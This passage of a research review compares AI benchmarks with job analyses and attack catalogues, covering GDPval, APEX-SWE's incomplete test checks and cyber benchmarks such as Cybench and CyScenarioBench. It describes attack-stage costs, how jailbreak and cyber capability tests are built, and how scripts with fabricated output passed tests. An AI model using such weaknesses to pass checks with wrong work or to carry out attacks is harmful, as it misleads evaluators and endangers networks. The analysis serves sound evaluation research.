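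Many of these figures come from large surveys, and small panels do worse. Dierdorff and Wilson estimated what panels of different sizes would achieve if they rated 100 tasks:

| Raters | Panel of 5 | Panel of 15 | Panel of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who do the job | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Supervisors, trainers and other senior experts | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Professional job analysts | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.91 |

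The last two rows are each based on only nine or ten estimates. The analysts' high agreement doesn't prove that they were right, since people with the same training can make the same mistakes. Workers may disagree partly because two people with the same job title often do different things. Still, the middle row is a reason to be careful with small panels of senior experts, the kind that AI developers tend to consult.

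Prunty and colleagues examined how well two groups agreed, 85 people recruited through employers and 325 recruited online. For each of five activities, people chose five cognitive capabilities, such as planning or working memory, and divided 100 points among them. The researchers put each group's averages in a table, with activities as rows and capabilities as columns.

The two groups largely agreed about which capabilities a given activity needs, with an average correlation of about 0.80. They agreed less about which activities depend most on a given capability, where the average was about 0.52. Prunty and colleagues mainly attributed the lower agreement to capabilities that few people had chosen. The correlation was 0.94 for language but −0.07 for causal reasoning (working out what caused what). Agreement was also low for rarely chosen activities such as coding, which only about 20 people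 rated and where the correlation was 0.23.

The two groups agreed about as well as two random halves of one group would, so their disagreement looks like noise from the small number of respondents rather than a real difference between the groups. More respondents would probably reduce it, but they are easier to find for office work than for tasks that only a few specialists have ever done.

AI models can supply more ratings, but those ratings may not be consistent. Prunty and colleagues had GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash rate nearly 20,000 benchmark questions on how much of each capability they demand. The two models' ratings correlated at 0.81 for reasoning about other people's beliefs and goals, but at only 0.09 for attention and self-control. The researchers dropped attention and one other capability because the ratings were so inconsistent.

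### How ISC2 writes an exam outline

ISC2 is a certification body best known for the CISSP, or Certified Information Systems Security Professional, a certificate for experienced security staff. ISC2 (2024) describes a job task analysis in three steps. Volunteers who already hold a certificate first review the current exam outline, removing outdated tasks and adding new ones. ISC2 then emails certificate holders a survey in which they rate the importance and frequency of the tasks, knowledge and skills, and can suggest others. A second group of volunteers reviews the results and produces a new outline, which sets the number of questions for each domain and task. (ISC2 uses "domain" for one section of the exam.)

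ISC2 usually repeats the analysis every three years. Each step takes six to nine months, so the whole process can last more than two years. Between analyses, ISC2 runs short surveys every two months to find out about new tools and methods.

The latest analysis for the CISSP changed the domain weights very little. According to ISC2's *Changes to CISSP Exam Weighting* (2023), Security and Risk Management rose from 15% to 16% of the exam in April 2024, and Software Development Security fell from 11% to 10%. The other six domains kept their shares. The English exam has 100 to 150 questions, so one percentage point is a question or two. All eight domains are also fairly close to 12.5%, the share each would have in an equal split.

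Security work may not have changed much between 2021 and 2024, or the larger changes may have been to tasks within each domain. The procedure probably also helps keep the outline stable, because it starts from the existing version and relies on people who passed earlier versions of the exam.

Other certificates use similar methods. After a new job task analysis, ISC2 (2025) revised the domains and weights of three advanced certificates, effective August 2025. ISACA, another certification body, uses what it calls a job practice analysis as the blueprint for its security manager exam. ISACA tells question writers to aim at people with three to five years of experience in the work.

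ISC2 requires CISSP candidates to have five years of full-time work in at least two of the eight domains, as well as a pass on the exam. A degree or another approved certificate can replace one of those years. Someone who passes the exam without the experience becomes an Associate of ISC2 and has six years to gain it.

### Certification questions as a test for AI

In April 2026, researchers at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology turned certification questions into a benchmark, *CyberCertBench* (Keppler, Elbez and Hagenmeyer, 2026). They collected 437 multiple-choice questions from websites where people share exam material, removed duplicates and questions with images or drag-and-drop answers, and checked the remaining questions and answers by hand. Each model received five sample questions before it answered and had to select every correct option and no wrong ones.

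Two of the four question sets concern operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as power grids and water plants. The best models did well on general knowledge and worse on specialised knowledge:

| Question set | Questions | Results against an 80% pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco networking | 200 | The best models passed |
| Fortinet, general concepts in industrial control | 43 | Many of the best models passed |
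| ISA/IEC 62443, a security standard for industrial control | 53 | One model passed, with 81% |
| Fortinet, setting up and managing its security products | 141 | None passed; the highest score was 62.4% |

Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet met the industrial standard, and it would have failed with one fewer correct answer. The models Keppler and colleagues name all date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to how well current systems would answer.

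Keppler and colleagues concluded that leading models had reached human expert level in general networking and security knowledge. Their human baseline was the 80% pass mark typical of professional exams, which they describe as the minimum for a certified professional. Working engineers who answered the same questions might have scored much higher, or lower on subjects outside their own jobs.

CyberCertBench also has no test plan like ISC2's. The number of questions on each subject depends on what people posted, and Keppler and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to post questions they found hard or surprising. Scenarios and practical configuration tasks are under-represented, so the benchmark leaves out much of what a network engineer does. The questions were public, so a high score could partly reflect memorized training data.

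Even a well-planned certification exam would support a narrower claim about an AI system than about a person. When someone with five years in security passes the CISSP, which isn't part of CyberCertBench, an employer can assume they have many abilities the exam never tested, such as keeping track of a project for a month and noticing when a colleague has misunderstood them. Prunty and colleagues point out that hiring methods focus on what distinguishes applicants, because nearly all adults share the more basic abilities. AI systems can have vast factual knowledge and still lack some of those abilities. An exam that leaves them out may represent the job well enough for people but under-represent it for a model.

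A pass on CyberCertBench therefore shows that a model can answer questions like those in the set, which is useful to know before relying on it for advice. It doesn't show that the model could defend a network, much less attack one. A low score also supports only a narrow claim. No model passed the Fortinet set, but that set covers the configuration of one company's products, and a model with access to the manuals might do far better.

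## How task lists have been used to build and check AI work benchmarks

People who write AI benchmarks usually pick an ability to measure, such as reasoning, and then find or write questions that seem to require it. They rarely start with a job analysis. More recently, several research groups have used O\*NET to choose a benchmark's tasks or to look for gaps in existing benchmarks. These groups studied ordinary work, but anyone checking the content of a dangerous capability evaluation would face most of the same problems.

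### How benchmark authors usually choose tasks

In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 78% of the benchmarks had a definition of what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. That leaves about 41% with a definition that specialists broadly accept.

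The experts also recorded how each benchmark's authors chose their tasks. Many authors combined several methods:

| Method | Used at least in part | Used alone |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted: define the range of tasks, then pick from it by judgment | 55.2% | 17.5% |
| Criterion: filter a larger collection by set rules | 46.2% | 10.8% |
| Convenience: take whatever is easy to get | At least 27.0% | 12.3% |
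| Random: define the range of tasks, then draw from it by chance | 17.1% | 7.0% |

Convenience sampling carries over the peculiarities of the original material. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics exam that bans calculators. Its writers choose numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score on the exam may not predict how well it handles larger numbers. About 43% of the benchmarks reused data from earlier benchmarks.

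Few benchmarks used random sampling, so most can't support a margin of error for the whole domain. Even a random sample represents only the collection it was drawn from.

Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. All these percentages are approximate because they depend on the experts' judgment. When two experts read the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

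Safety benchmarks have similar problems. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 of them, including tests for bias, harmful answers and resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards. It found that 81% test only risks specified in advance, often with a fixed set of prompts. Only about a third document their blind spots. 38% explicitly tie their definitions or measures to an outside framework, regulation or social standard, and readers have no outside list to check the rest against.

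AIR 2024, one of the benchmarks that Yu and colleagues examined closely, has a list of risk categories drawn from eight government regulations and 16 company policies. It compares three earlier benchmarks with one level of that list. The broadest covered 71% of the categories. Its gaps included automated decision-making and discrimination against protected groups.

This is a useful check, much like comparing an exam with a job analysis. But AIR 2024 lists harms that regulators and companies want to prevent, whereas a dangerous capability evaluation needs to sample the work required to cause a harm. A benchmark could cover a category such as weapons with a single question and still provide almost no evidence of whether a model can do that work.

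### Building a benchmark from occupations

Proposals to base AI tests on occupational data predate the benchmarks that now do so. Dorsey made an early one for the OECD, and del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler made another in a 2025 paper for the Brookings Institution.

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) built *GDPval*, a large OpenAI benchmark, around the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. Within each sector, they chose the mostly digital occupations with the highest total earnings. They had GPT-4o label each of an occupation's O\*NET tasks as digital or not, then weighted the tasks by O\*NET's ratings for relevance, importance and frequency. An occupation counted as mostly digital if at least 60% of its weighted tasks were digital. This produced 44 occupations, from compliance officers to audio and video technicians, whose members together earn about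 $3 trillion a year.

OpenAI then recruited people from these occupations to write the tasks. The writers needed at least four years of experience and had 14 on average. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a deliverable such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck. One task is to draw a stage plot for a touring band, showing where every microphone, amplifier and monitor goes. The median task takes a professional four hours. Other experts reviewed each task five times on average, and the writers revised it in response.

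The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation, and OpenAI has released 220 of them. This simple test plan gives small and large occupations equal weight, which makes it easier to compare scores between occupations but harder to draw conclusions about the economy from the overall score.

The writers matched each request to O\*NET's tasks for their occupation to make sure that the benchmark covered a broad range. They wrote from their own experience, so O\*NET seems to have been used more to check the collection than to choose tasks for it. Writing from experience may have favoured work that comes to mind easily, as the National Research Council suspected of the Navy's experts. Experts also rated how representative each task was of their occupation, and the average was 4.43 out of 5. As with Lawshe's ratio, high ratings for each task don't show that the tasks together cover the job.

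GDPval's coverage of work depends on whether one counts general activities or specific tasks. Patwardhan and colleagues found that the public tasks involve 26 of O\*NET's 41 general work activities, or 63%. The same tasks correspond to 208 task statements. O\*NET has about 20 statements per occupation, so 44 typical occupations would have roughly 900, and the public tasks would cover a little under a quarter of them. The full set of tasks may cover more.

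Patwardhan and colleagues left physical work, tasks that require talking to other people, and tasks that depend heavily on tacit knowledge (knowledge that is hard to put into words) out of GDPval. Its prompts also provide context that an employee would normally have to discover. When the researchers removed this context, shortening prompts to 42% of their original length on average, GPT-5 did worse and struggled to work out the missing context. The scores therefore measure how well models do self-contained work that someone else has already defined.

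Choosing occupations by total wages makes sense for a benchmark about the economy. It would be a poor rule for a dangerous capability evaluation, because an attack may depend on a speciality that employs a few hundred people and contributes almost nothing to GDP.

### GDPval scores since 2025

OpenAI scored the public tasks by asking experts in each occupation to compare a model's deliverable with a professional's without knowing which was which. In the first results, from 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, and the experts judged 47.6% of its deliverables to be as good as the professional's or better. In a later update, the best model reached roughly 74%. These judgments are noisy, since two human graders agreed only 71% of the time.

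The most recent scores use a different scale. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, from a company that compares AI models, gives them a command line and web access and then rates them through blind comparisons of their work. The ratings use Elo, the system that chess players use. In late November 2026 the leading models were:

| Model | Rating | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1866 | ±26 |
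| Muse Wonder Full | 1857 | ±25 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1856 | ±27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1838 | ±23 |

The first three are effectively tied. Artificial Analysis fixes the scale by rating DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600. On the usual Elo scale, a 266-point lead means winning about 82% of comparisons. But these ratings compare models only with other models, so nobody can convert them into a win rate against professionals, and they do not show how far the leaders have moved beyond the 74% figure.

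### An audit of 43 benchmarks

O\*NET can also be used to check existing benchmarks. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, 2026) compares the 72,342 tasks in 43 benchmarks for AI agents with the work of all 1,016 occupations in O\*NET's classification. O\*NET collects data for 923 of them. AI agents are systems that carry out tasks over many steps by using tools such as a web browser.

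GPT-5 labeled each benchmark task with every category it involved from two lists. The domain list groups occupations and their tasks into 23 job families, such as legal work or management. The skill list groups O\*NET's 41 general work activities under broader headings, although O\*NET itself uses "skill" to mean something else.

Mapping all 72,342 tasks would have been expensive, and many are nearly identical, so Wang and colleagues mapped 10,288. For the larger benchmarks, they added tasks in batches of five until new batches contributed few new categories. This rule can miss a rare category in a large benchmark such as WorkArena, from which they took 300 of 16,833 tasks. They tested the rule by reshuffling only the tasks they had already sampled, so the test could not reveal categories the sample had missed.

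Two human annotators then checked the model's work on a random sample of 90 tasks. Their agreement with the model was 90.9% for domains and 89.3% for skills. A further check by three graduate students gave slightly higher figures. Most disagreements concerned vague tasks, such as "Build a music recommendation system", which could count as media work or as programming.

Wang and colleagues define coverage as:

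coverage = number of different categories touched / number of categories on the list

Together, the 43 benchmarks covered 56.5% of the domain list and 85.4% of the skill list. These percentages correspond to 13 of 23 job families and 35 of 41 general activities. Each benchmark's domain score is also a multiple of 1/23, so the researchers seem to have counted job families rather than the 5,806 computer-related tasks lower down the same list. Counting those tasks would almost certainly have given a much lower figure.

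GDPval included tasks from 11 job families with only 220 public tasks, and the other 42 benchmarks together added only two more families.

### What the coverage formula misses

Coverage counts a category with one task the same as a category with a thousand. Suppose a list has four categories. A benchmark with 250 tasks in each has 100% coverage, and so does a benchmark with 997 tasks in the first category and one in each of the others. A third benchmark, with 500 tasks in each of two categories, has only 50% coverage, even though it tests its second category far more thoroughly than the lopsided benchmark does.

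Real benchmarks are lopsided in just this way. Wang and colleagues found that programming and mathematics dominate, although occupations in that family account for only 7.6% of US employment. Other kinds of office work appear much less often:

| Job family | Share of the work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
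| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

All three count as covered, so a legal department that saw only the coverage figure would not know that about one example in 300 concerned its work.

The skill list has the same imbalance. The benchmarks concentrate on getting information and working with computers, and include few activities that involve other people. Wang and colleagues suspect that much of this imbalance arises because researchers prefer tasks that are easy to describe and easy to check automatically.

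Wang and colleagues also compare each category's share of a benchmark with its share of employment, which is much more informative than the coverage figure. Nobody has employment statistics for harmful work, so a tester would need experts to judge how much weight each category deserves.

The formula also doesn't measure difficulty. Fixing one cell in a spreadsheet and rebuilding a company's budget could both count as working with computers. Wang and colleagues found that 27% of the tasks involve only one of the 41 activities, while about a third involve four or more. Many of the single-activity tasks are probably fragments of what an employee would do.

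### Different counts from the same list

Hudson (2026), in *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation*, used many more benchmarks but arrived at a much lower figure. Hudson, who works at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, wanted to help banks decide which models to consider for a given use. The paper sorts 452 publicly reported benchmarks into the same 41 general activities, and only 24 of the activities have any benchmark. The other 17 are physical and managerial activities, such as operating vehicles, coaching, negotiating and staffing. More than 300 benchmarks map to processing information, and more than 300 to making decisions and solving problems.

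Four published counts now use this list:

| Who counted | What they counted | General activities touched, out of 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Patwardhan and colleagues | GDPval's 220 public tasks | 26 |
| Wang and colleagues | The same 220 tasks | 24 |
| Wang and colleagues | 43 agent benchmarks | 35 |
| Hudson | 452 public benchmarks | 24 |

The first two rows are close, but the last two are hard to compare. Hudson classified each benchmark as a whole by what it mainly measures, whereas Wang and colleagues' model labelled individual tasks with every activity they involved. Wang and colleagues also included benchmarks of social interaction and physical work. They acknowledge that many of O\*NET's activities can be either digital or physical, so a computer task can count towards an activity that many people do with their hands.

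Some of Hudson's rules are also loose. A test of factual recall counts towards "Evaluating Information to Determine Compliance with Standards", although few compliance officers would consider such a test a sample of their work. Hudson calls the assignments a candidate set rather than a definitive one.

Much of the gap between 35 and 24 may come from different rules for assigning tasks to categories, rather than from a disagreement about how much work AI benchmarks cover. Two teams that mapped the same benchmark onto a list of attack steps could differ just as much. Readers therefore need to know the rule for assigning tasks as well as the level of the list.

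### The part of the work that gets scored

A benchmark with the right tasks can still fall short if its scoring checks only part of what each task requires. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) examines benchmarks of office and software work for this problem.

The researchers first made a shorter list of work activities, because they considered O\*NET's lower levels too fine for labelling benchmarks and its top level a poor fit for their purpose. From 18,796 task statements, they kept those for occupations that need at least a medium amount of preparation and removed tasks that were mainly physical labour, performance or routine clerical work. This left 12,464 statements. They used software to group a subset of these by meaning into 108 clusters, then merged the clusters into 18 activities with help from a language model. The activities include analysis,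 troubleshooting, record-keeping and emergency response.

Two reviewers who saw only example tasks recognised 15 and 16 of the 18 activities, and both matched all 18 once they had the definitions. Analysis has 1,732 of the statements and rule enforcement has 30, so a benchmark that covered each activity once would still be far from a balanced sample.

Hua and colleagues then proposed four things that every work benchmark should state. Their main example is a task from APEX-SWE, a software engineering benchmark, in which a model has to write a script that copies a list of users to cloud storage:

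| What to state | What it means | In the APEX-SWE task |
|---|---|---|
| Represented activity | The kind of work the task stands for | Following a procedure and keeping records |
| Tested setting | The materials, tools, role and starting point | The list, login details and a simulated cloud service |
| Required work product | What the work must leave for the next person or system | A working script, and an uploaded file with the same users as the list |
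| Evaluated result | The part of that product that the score checks | The script runs and puts a non-empty file of the right format in the right place |

The last two rows don't match, because no test compares the uploaded users with the original list. To see whether this mattered, Hua and colleagues wrote three faulty scripts. One uploaded five made-up users, one uploaded only the first user, and one scrambled every email address. All three passed all six tests. After they added one check comparing the two lists, all three scripts failed and the correct solution still passed.

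They then examined the tests for all 25 public tasks in APEX-SWE's Integration category, which involves connecting cloud and business services. In 12 tasks, the tests checked everything in the main deliverable that should have come from the source data. In ten they checked some of it, and in three none, so a deliverable with altered data could pass in 13 of the 25. In one of these tasks, a script passed all 14 tests without ever opening the customer support system. It produced an empty table and reported that it had archived no tickets.

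The researchers confirmed the problem in two tasks by running faulty scripts and judged the other 11 by reading the test code. Two researchers coded the 25 tasks independently and agreed on 21. After they clarified their definitions, a third researcher agreed with the final coding on all 25, though these were the same tasks they had used to clarify the definitions. The audit shows that wrong work could pass, but not how often AI models have passed with wrong work.

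The gaps were mostly in tasks with many records. Eleven of the 13 faulty tests concerned collections such as a list of customers, while ten of the 12 complete ones concerned a single record or value. A tester can check a ticket number with one line of code but has to do more work to check every row of a report. Scoring, like task selection, can thus leave out part of the domain because it is harder to grade.

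Coverage figures do not show whether a model can pass a task without doing the work properly. Under Wang and colleagues' formula, the user-list task could count towards an activity such as documenting information, even though a model could pass it by uploading fictional people. In Kane's terms, the first inference, from performance to score, has failed, and choosing tasks more carefully cannot fix that.

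Hua and colleagues count a missing check as an evaluation gap only if the task's own materials or the benchmark's stated claim requires that check. OfficeQA Pro, for example, contains questions about a collection of US Treasury bulletins and is described as a test of reasoning grounded in those documents, but it scores only the final number. A model could get the number right from memory, so the lack of a check that it used the documents is a gap.

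One GDPval task is to create a tool for assessing the risk of giving federal grants to different applicants. In a real agency, someone would also have to approve and file the tool, but OpenAI does not claim that GDPval tests those steps. Hua and colleagues call this a scope boundary. The score is still valid for what OpenAI claimed, as long as nobody cites it as evidence that a model can run a grant office.

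In a dangerous capability evaluation, missing checks like those in APEX-SWE would make a model look more capable than it is. Pass/fail scoring can make a model look less capable than it is, and Yu and colleagues found that 79% of safety benchmarks rely mainly or entirely on pass/fail results. On a long test scored this way, a model that completes nine of ten steps gets the same zero as a model that completes none, even if its user could easily have done the tenth.

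## How much of a cyberattack current benchmarks test

Most cyber benchmarks published up to 2025 test single steps of an attack, such as finding a flaw in one program. A real intrusion takes many steps, and each depends on earlier ones. To measure how much of an attack a benchmark covers, a researcher needs a list of what attackers do and some idea of how much each item matters. Good public lists exist, but there is little evidence about the importance of each item. Several tests from 2026 link many steps together, and the best models now complete some of them.

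### Lists of what attackers do

The best-known list is MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attacker behaviour that the non-profit MITRE compiles from real incidents. Its two main levels are tactics, which are goals such as getting into a network, and techniques, which are specific ways of achieving those goals. The version for company networks that researchers used in 2025 had 14 tactics, from reconnaissance (studying the target) to impact (doing the damage).

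ATT&CK's entries come from attacks rather than occupations, so it includes criminal work that O\*NET can't. But it leaves out anything no defender has noticed. Its list of tactics also doesn't show how much time or skill each takes, or which steps depend on others.

Attack-chain models divide a cyberattack into ordered stages. The most widely used, from the defence company Lockheed Martin, has seven: reconnaissance, weaponization (preparing the tools), delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and actions on objectives. This model is coarse and has no separate stage for lateral movement (moving between machines inside a network), which ATT&CK treats as its own tactic.

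Lists of work roles, such as the NICE Framework, include planning and other support work that a catalogue of intrusions leaves out. However, NICE no longer contains the military attack roles.

Researchers can also interview practitioners, as Happe and Cito (2023) did with offensive security professionals in *Understanding Hackers' Work*. Interviews can reveal how someone decides what to try next, which is hard to reconstruct from the traces of an attack. However, people who agree to be interviewed mostly break into systems with permission. Missotten, Rimmer and colleagues, in *On the Potential of LLMs for Offensive Security*, point out that contracts limit how long a professional test can last, so testers rarely spend as long inside a network as a real intruder may.

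### Google DeepMind's attempt to start from real cases

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) is an early attempt to derive tests from observed attacks. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, analysed more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with other incident records. From these they chose seven typical kinds of attack, including phishing, malware and denial of service, looking for kinds that were common, harmful and likely to benefit from AI.

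The 12,000 cases seem to come from attackers' use of Google's Gemini models, so they would not include work that attackers did by hand or with another company's model.

Rodriguez and colleagues argued that AI is dangerous mainly because it could make expensive stages of an attack cheap. To find the expensive stages, they asked ten of Google's offensive security experts to estimate what it would take to repeat 13 major attacks from 2010 onwards. The experts assumed that a colleague of middling skill would do the work without AI. Each expert estimated the days of work and the expenses for every stage of two attacks, and the researchers converted the days into money at $500,000 a year. The average shares were:

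| Stage | Share of the attack's cost |
|---|---|
| Weaponization | 35.9% |
| Reconnaissance | 19.2% |
| Actions on objectives | 17.6% |
| Exploitation | 9.8% |
| Delivery | 8.3% |
| Command and control | 6.4% |
| Installation | 3.2% |

The researchers called a stage a bottleneck if it accounted for at least 10% of an attack's total cost. On these averages, halving the cost of weaponization would make an attack about 18% cheaper, while halving the cost of installation would save less than 2%. Test writers could use such figures to decide how much of a test to devote to each stage.

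The figures are sensitive to which attacks are included, though. Leaving out the 2020 SolarWinds breach alone reduces the share for actions on objectives from 17.6% to 11%. The figures also describe a Google security expert. A novice might be completely unable to do a stage that takes an expert very little effort, and the attack would then fail at that stage.

Rodriguez and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 unpublished challenges from Pattern Labs, the company where Gekker and colleagues worked. The model solved 11 of them, including one of the 12 hardest. It succeeded on 40% of the tasks about staying unnoticed, but only about 6% of those about exploiting a flaw. The researchers concluded that the model could not give attackers breakthrough capabilities, and that existing evaluations concentrated on exploiting flaws and neglected reconnaissance, evasion and persistence (keeping access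 once inside).

These scores are now of historical interest only. The model was weak by current standards, and it could run only 30 commands per challenge.

### Six benchmarks and 14 tactics

Later in 2025, Missotten and colleagues at KU Leuven and Belgium's Royal Military Academy compared six benchmarks with ATT&CK's 14 tactics. For five, they relied on what each benchmark's authors had written about the tactics or techniques involved. They classified the sixth, MHBench, themselves from its authors' descriptions because its code was not public.

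Missotten and colleagues grouped three tactics as initial compromise (reconnaissance, resource development and initial access) and four as post-compromise (persistence, privilege escalation, lateral movement and collection). They left out the remaining seven, which can come up at various points after the break-in.

The first two columns of figures below are theirs, and the others follow from their tactic-by-tactic percentages:

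| Benchmark | Initial compromise | Post-compromise | Lateral movement alone | Tactics touched, out of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Pentest-Benchmark | 69% | 15% | 0% | 6 |
| AutoAttacker | 28% | 28% | 6% | 11 |
| NYU CTF Bench | 7% | 25% | 0% | 10 |
| 3CB | 13% | 33% | 7% | 13 |
| GoAD | 10% | 10% | 10% | 4 |
| MHBench | 17% | 42% | 11% | 10 |

Only AI-Pentest-Benchmark has more initial work than post-compromise work. If a benchmark gave every tactic an equal share, the four post-compromise tactics would make up 29% of it. Their share is higher than that in MHBench and 3CB, and almost as high in AutoAttacker. So the table alone doesn't show that benchmarks in general cover too little of what happens after a break-in. To conclude that, we would need a reason to think the post-compromise tactics should get much more than an equal share.

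The last column shows each benchmark's coverage, calculated with the formula that Wang and colleagues used for office work. 3CB has the highest coverage of the six and GoAD the lowest. But 3CB has about one target machine per scenario, so it can test each tactic separately but not whether a model can link them. GoAD is a simulated Windows company network with several connected machines. When Happe and Cito tried language models on it, the models often pursued pointless strategies and lost track of what they had found. MHBench has ten networks of 25 to 50 machines each, but none of them runs Windows, which most companies use.

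Missotten and colleagues regard a mapping to ATT&CK as the minimum needed to compare benchmarks. They warn that the mapping does not show how hard the tasks are or whether they depend on each other.

### Do attackers spend 80% of their time on lateral movement?

Missotten and colleagues think some tactics deserve more than an equal share of a benchmark. They argue that attackers spend roughly 80% of their time on lateral movement, which makes up between 0 and 11% of the six benchmarks. If the 80% estimate is right, the benchmarks test lateral movement far too little.

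The 80% figure comes from a 2016 white paper by the security company Smokescreen. The paper is no longer online at its original address, so readers can't easily check whose time Smokescreen measured or how.

The comparison also depends heavily on what Smokescreen counted as lateral movement. ATT&CK has separate tactics for discovery (finding out what is on the network) and credential access (obtaining passwords and the like), but an intruder does both while moving between machines. If Smokescreen included them, the relevant benchmark share is discovery, credential access and lateral movement combined, which is 90% of GoAD and 39% of MHBench, but only 7% of AI-Pentest-Benchmark.

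Missotten and colleagues also cite two industry statistics. In 2023, attackers exploited new flaws an average of five days after the software's maker released a fix. In 2024, the median intruder spent 11 days in a network before anyone noticed. The first figure measures how fast attackers react to a fix, and an intruder may do nothing for most of the 11 days, so neither figure measures how much work an attack takes. The median time to discovery was 205 days in 2014, so a breakdown of attack time from 2016 may not apply to intrusions that now last less than two weeks.

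The estimates from Google's experts point in a different direction. Adding up their stages, about 73% of an attack's cost falls on work up to and including exploitation, and 27% on everything afterwards. This doesn't refute the 80% figure, because the experts estimated the cost of the whole operation, including preparation, rather than time inside the network. But a test writer who used their weights would find different gaps. The table below compares them with the average shares across the six benchmarks:

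| Part of the attack | Average share of the six benchmarks | Share of cost, according to Google's experts |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 13% | 19% |
| Preparing resources and tools | 1% | 36% |
| Achieving the attacker's final aim | 8% | 18% |

The two lists match only roughly. The second row pairs ATT&CK's resource development with weaponization, but some tasks in which a model writes an attack program probably count under other tactics. The third row pairs collection, exfiltration (removing data) and impact with actions on objectives. Even so, the largest gap by Google's weights is in preparation.

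A job analysis would normally supply these weights by surveying many people who know the work. Rodriguez and colleagues came closest to this, but they asked only ten people from one company. Time alone would also be a poor weight, for the same reason that frequency is a poor weight on a nursing exam.

Some gaps are clear without any weights. AI-Pentest-Benchmark and NYU CTF Bench don't test lateral movement, and no benchmark with only one machine can. There is therefore a good case for testing connected attacks even if the 80% figure is wrong.

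### Questions, puzzles and practical work

Many cyber benchmarks consist of questions, which researchers usually sort by topic rather than by attack stage. In *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report*, Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) used ten cybersecurity topics to sort questions from the benchmarks on which they tested a Cisco security model. They found that application security was heavily over-represented, while security operations, which includes monitoring a company's systems for trouble, had too few questions. They described cloud security as under-represented in the text but over-represented in a chart caption.

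A topic can be "over-represented" only relative to a target share. Weerawardhena and colleagues set no targets, so they seem to have assumed a roughly even split across their ten topics. That is at least as hard to justify here as it would be for an exam. The topics also cover the whole field of security, including regulation and staff training, which an attacker can mostly ignore.

A model may answer questions well but be unable to act on what it knows. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) tests for this by combining existing question sets with hacking puzzles, small simulated networks, privacy tasks, and contests in which AI agents attack and defend simultaneously. The researchers summarised the results as 70–89% on knowledge and 20–50% on practical work. These ranges are approximate, as GPT-5 scored 61% on one knowledge test and 60%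 on the simulated networks. On puzzles about hacking robots, the researchers' own model solved six of 27, or 22%.

CAIBench also has far more knowledge questions (more than 10,000) than practical challenges (about 140), so an overall score that counted every item equally would almost entirely measure knowledge. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues avoided this by reporting the categories separately. They said they could not guarantee that their results carry over to real security jobs.

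Models have since improved, at least on puzzles. The best model in CAIBench solved 46% of Cybench, a set of puzzles from hacking competitions. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) found that GPT-5.5 solved 94.1%, at an average cost of $1.16 per solved puzzle. The two studies used different set-ups, and *Beyond Success Rate* allowed three answers per attempt, so some of the improvement may come from these differences. Even so, Cybench has little room left to distinguish the strongest models.

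Two newer models scored far lower, with GPT-5.6 Sol at 9.4% and Claude Fable 5 at zero. Sol refused 106 of its 117 attempts and Fable refused all of its own, so these scores measure the models' safeguards rather than their skill.

Kassianik and colleagues also tested defensive work, the area where Weerawardhena and colleagues had found too few questions. Models investigated two recorded security incidents by searching logs and answering 31 questions. Claude Opus 4.8 earned 93.9% of the points. But the incidents and answers have been public since 2017, and some models could answer many questions without looking at the logs.

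### Tests of whole attacks

A model that can usually complete each step of a long attack may still usually fail to complete the whole attack. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and a model has a 95% chance of completing each one but cannot retry a failed step. It would complete the whole attack only 19% of the time. A model with a 99% chance per step would complete it 72% of the time. A benchmark that tests the steps separately would score these two models as nearly equal.

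The security company Irregular designed *CyScenarioBench* around this problem. Its analysts study real incidents and identify the attackers' decisions and constraints. They turn these into an attack tree, a diagram of the possible routes and what each step requires, and then build a new simulated organisation in which a model has to find a route. The simulation includes employees who respond to messages and security tools that react to the model's actions.

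The benchmark has three levels. The lowest tests one task, the next tests a sequence of steps along one branch of the attack tree, and the highest tests a full campaign with several possible routes. Among publicly described cyber tests, this one comes close to the logic of a job analysis because its scenarios start from a study of the work. Attack trees also record which steps depend on which, which ATT&CK and the NICE Framework do not.

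Irregular keeps the scenarios private so that models can't memorise them, but this also means outsiders can't map them to ATT&CK or check whether the chosen incidents are typical. Irregular acknowledges that its simulations can't fully reproduce the people and defences of a real organisation.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an average success rate on CyScenarioBench of 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 59% for OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra. Astra also solved 20 of 22 stand-alone challenges, but Irregular counted a challenge as solved if Astra succeeded at least once. A model that succeeds half the time has a 97% chance of at least one success in five tries. The gap of about 30 percentage points between Astra's two results is therefore not a reliable measure of how much linking the steps together lowered its success rate.

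### The UK's network ranges

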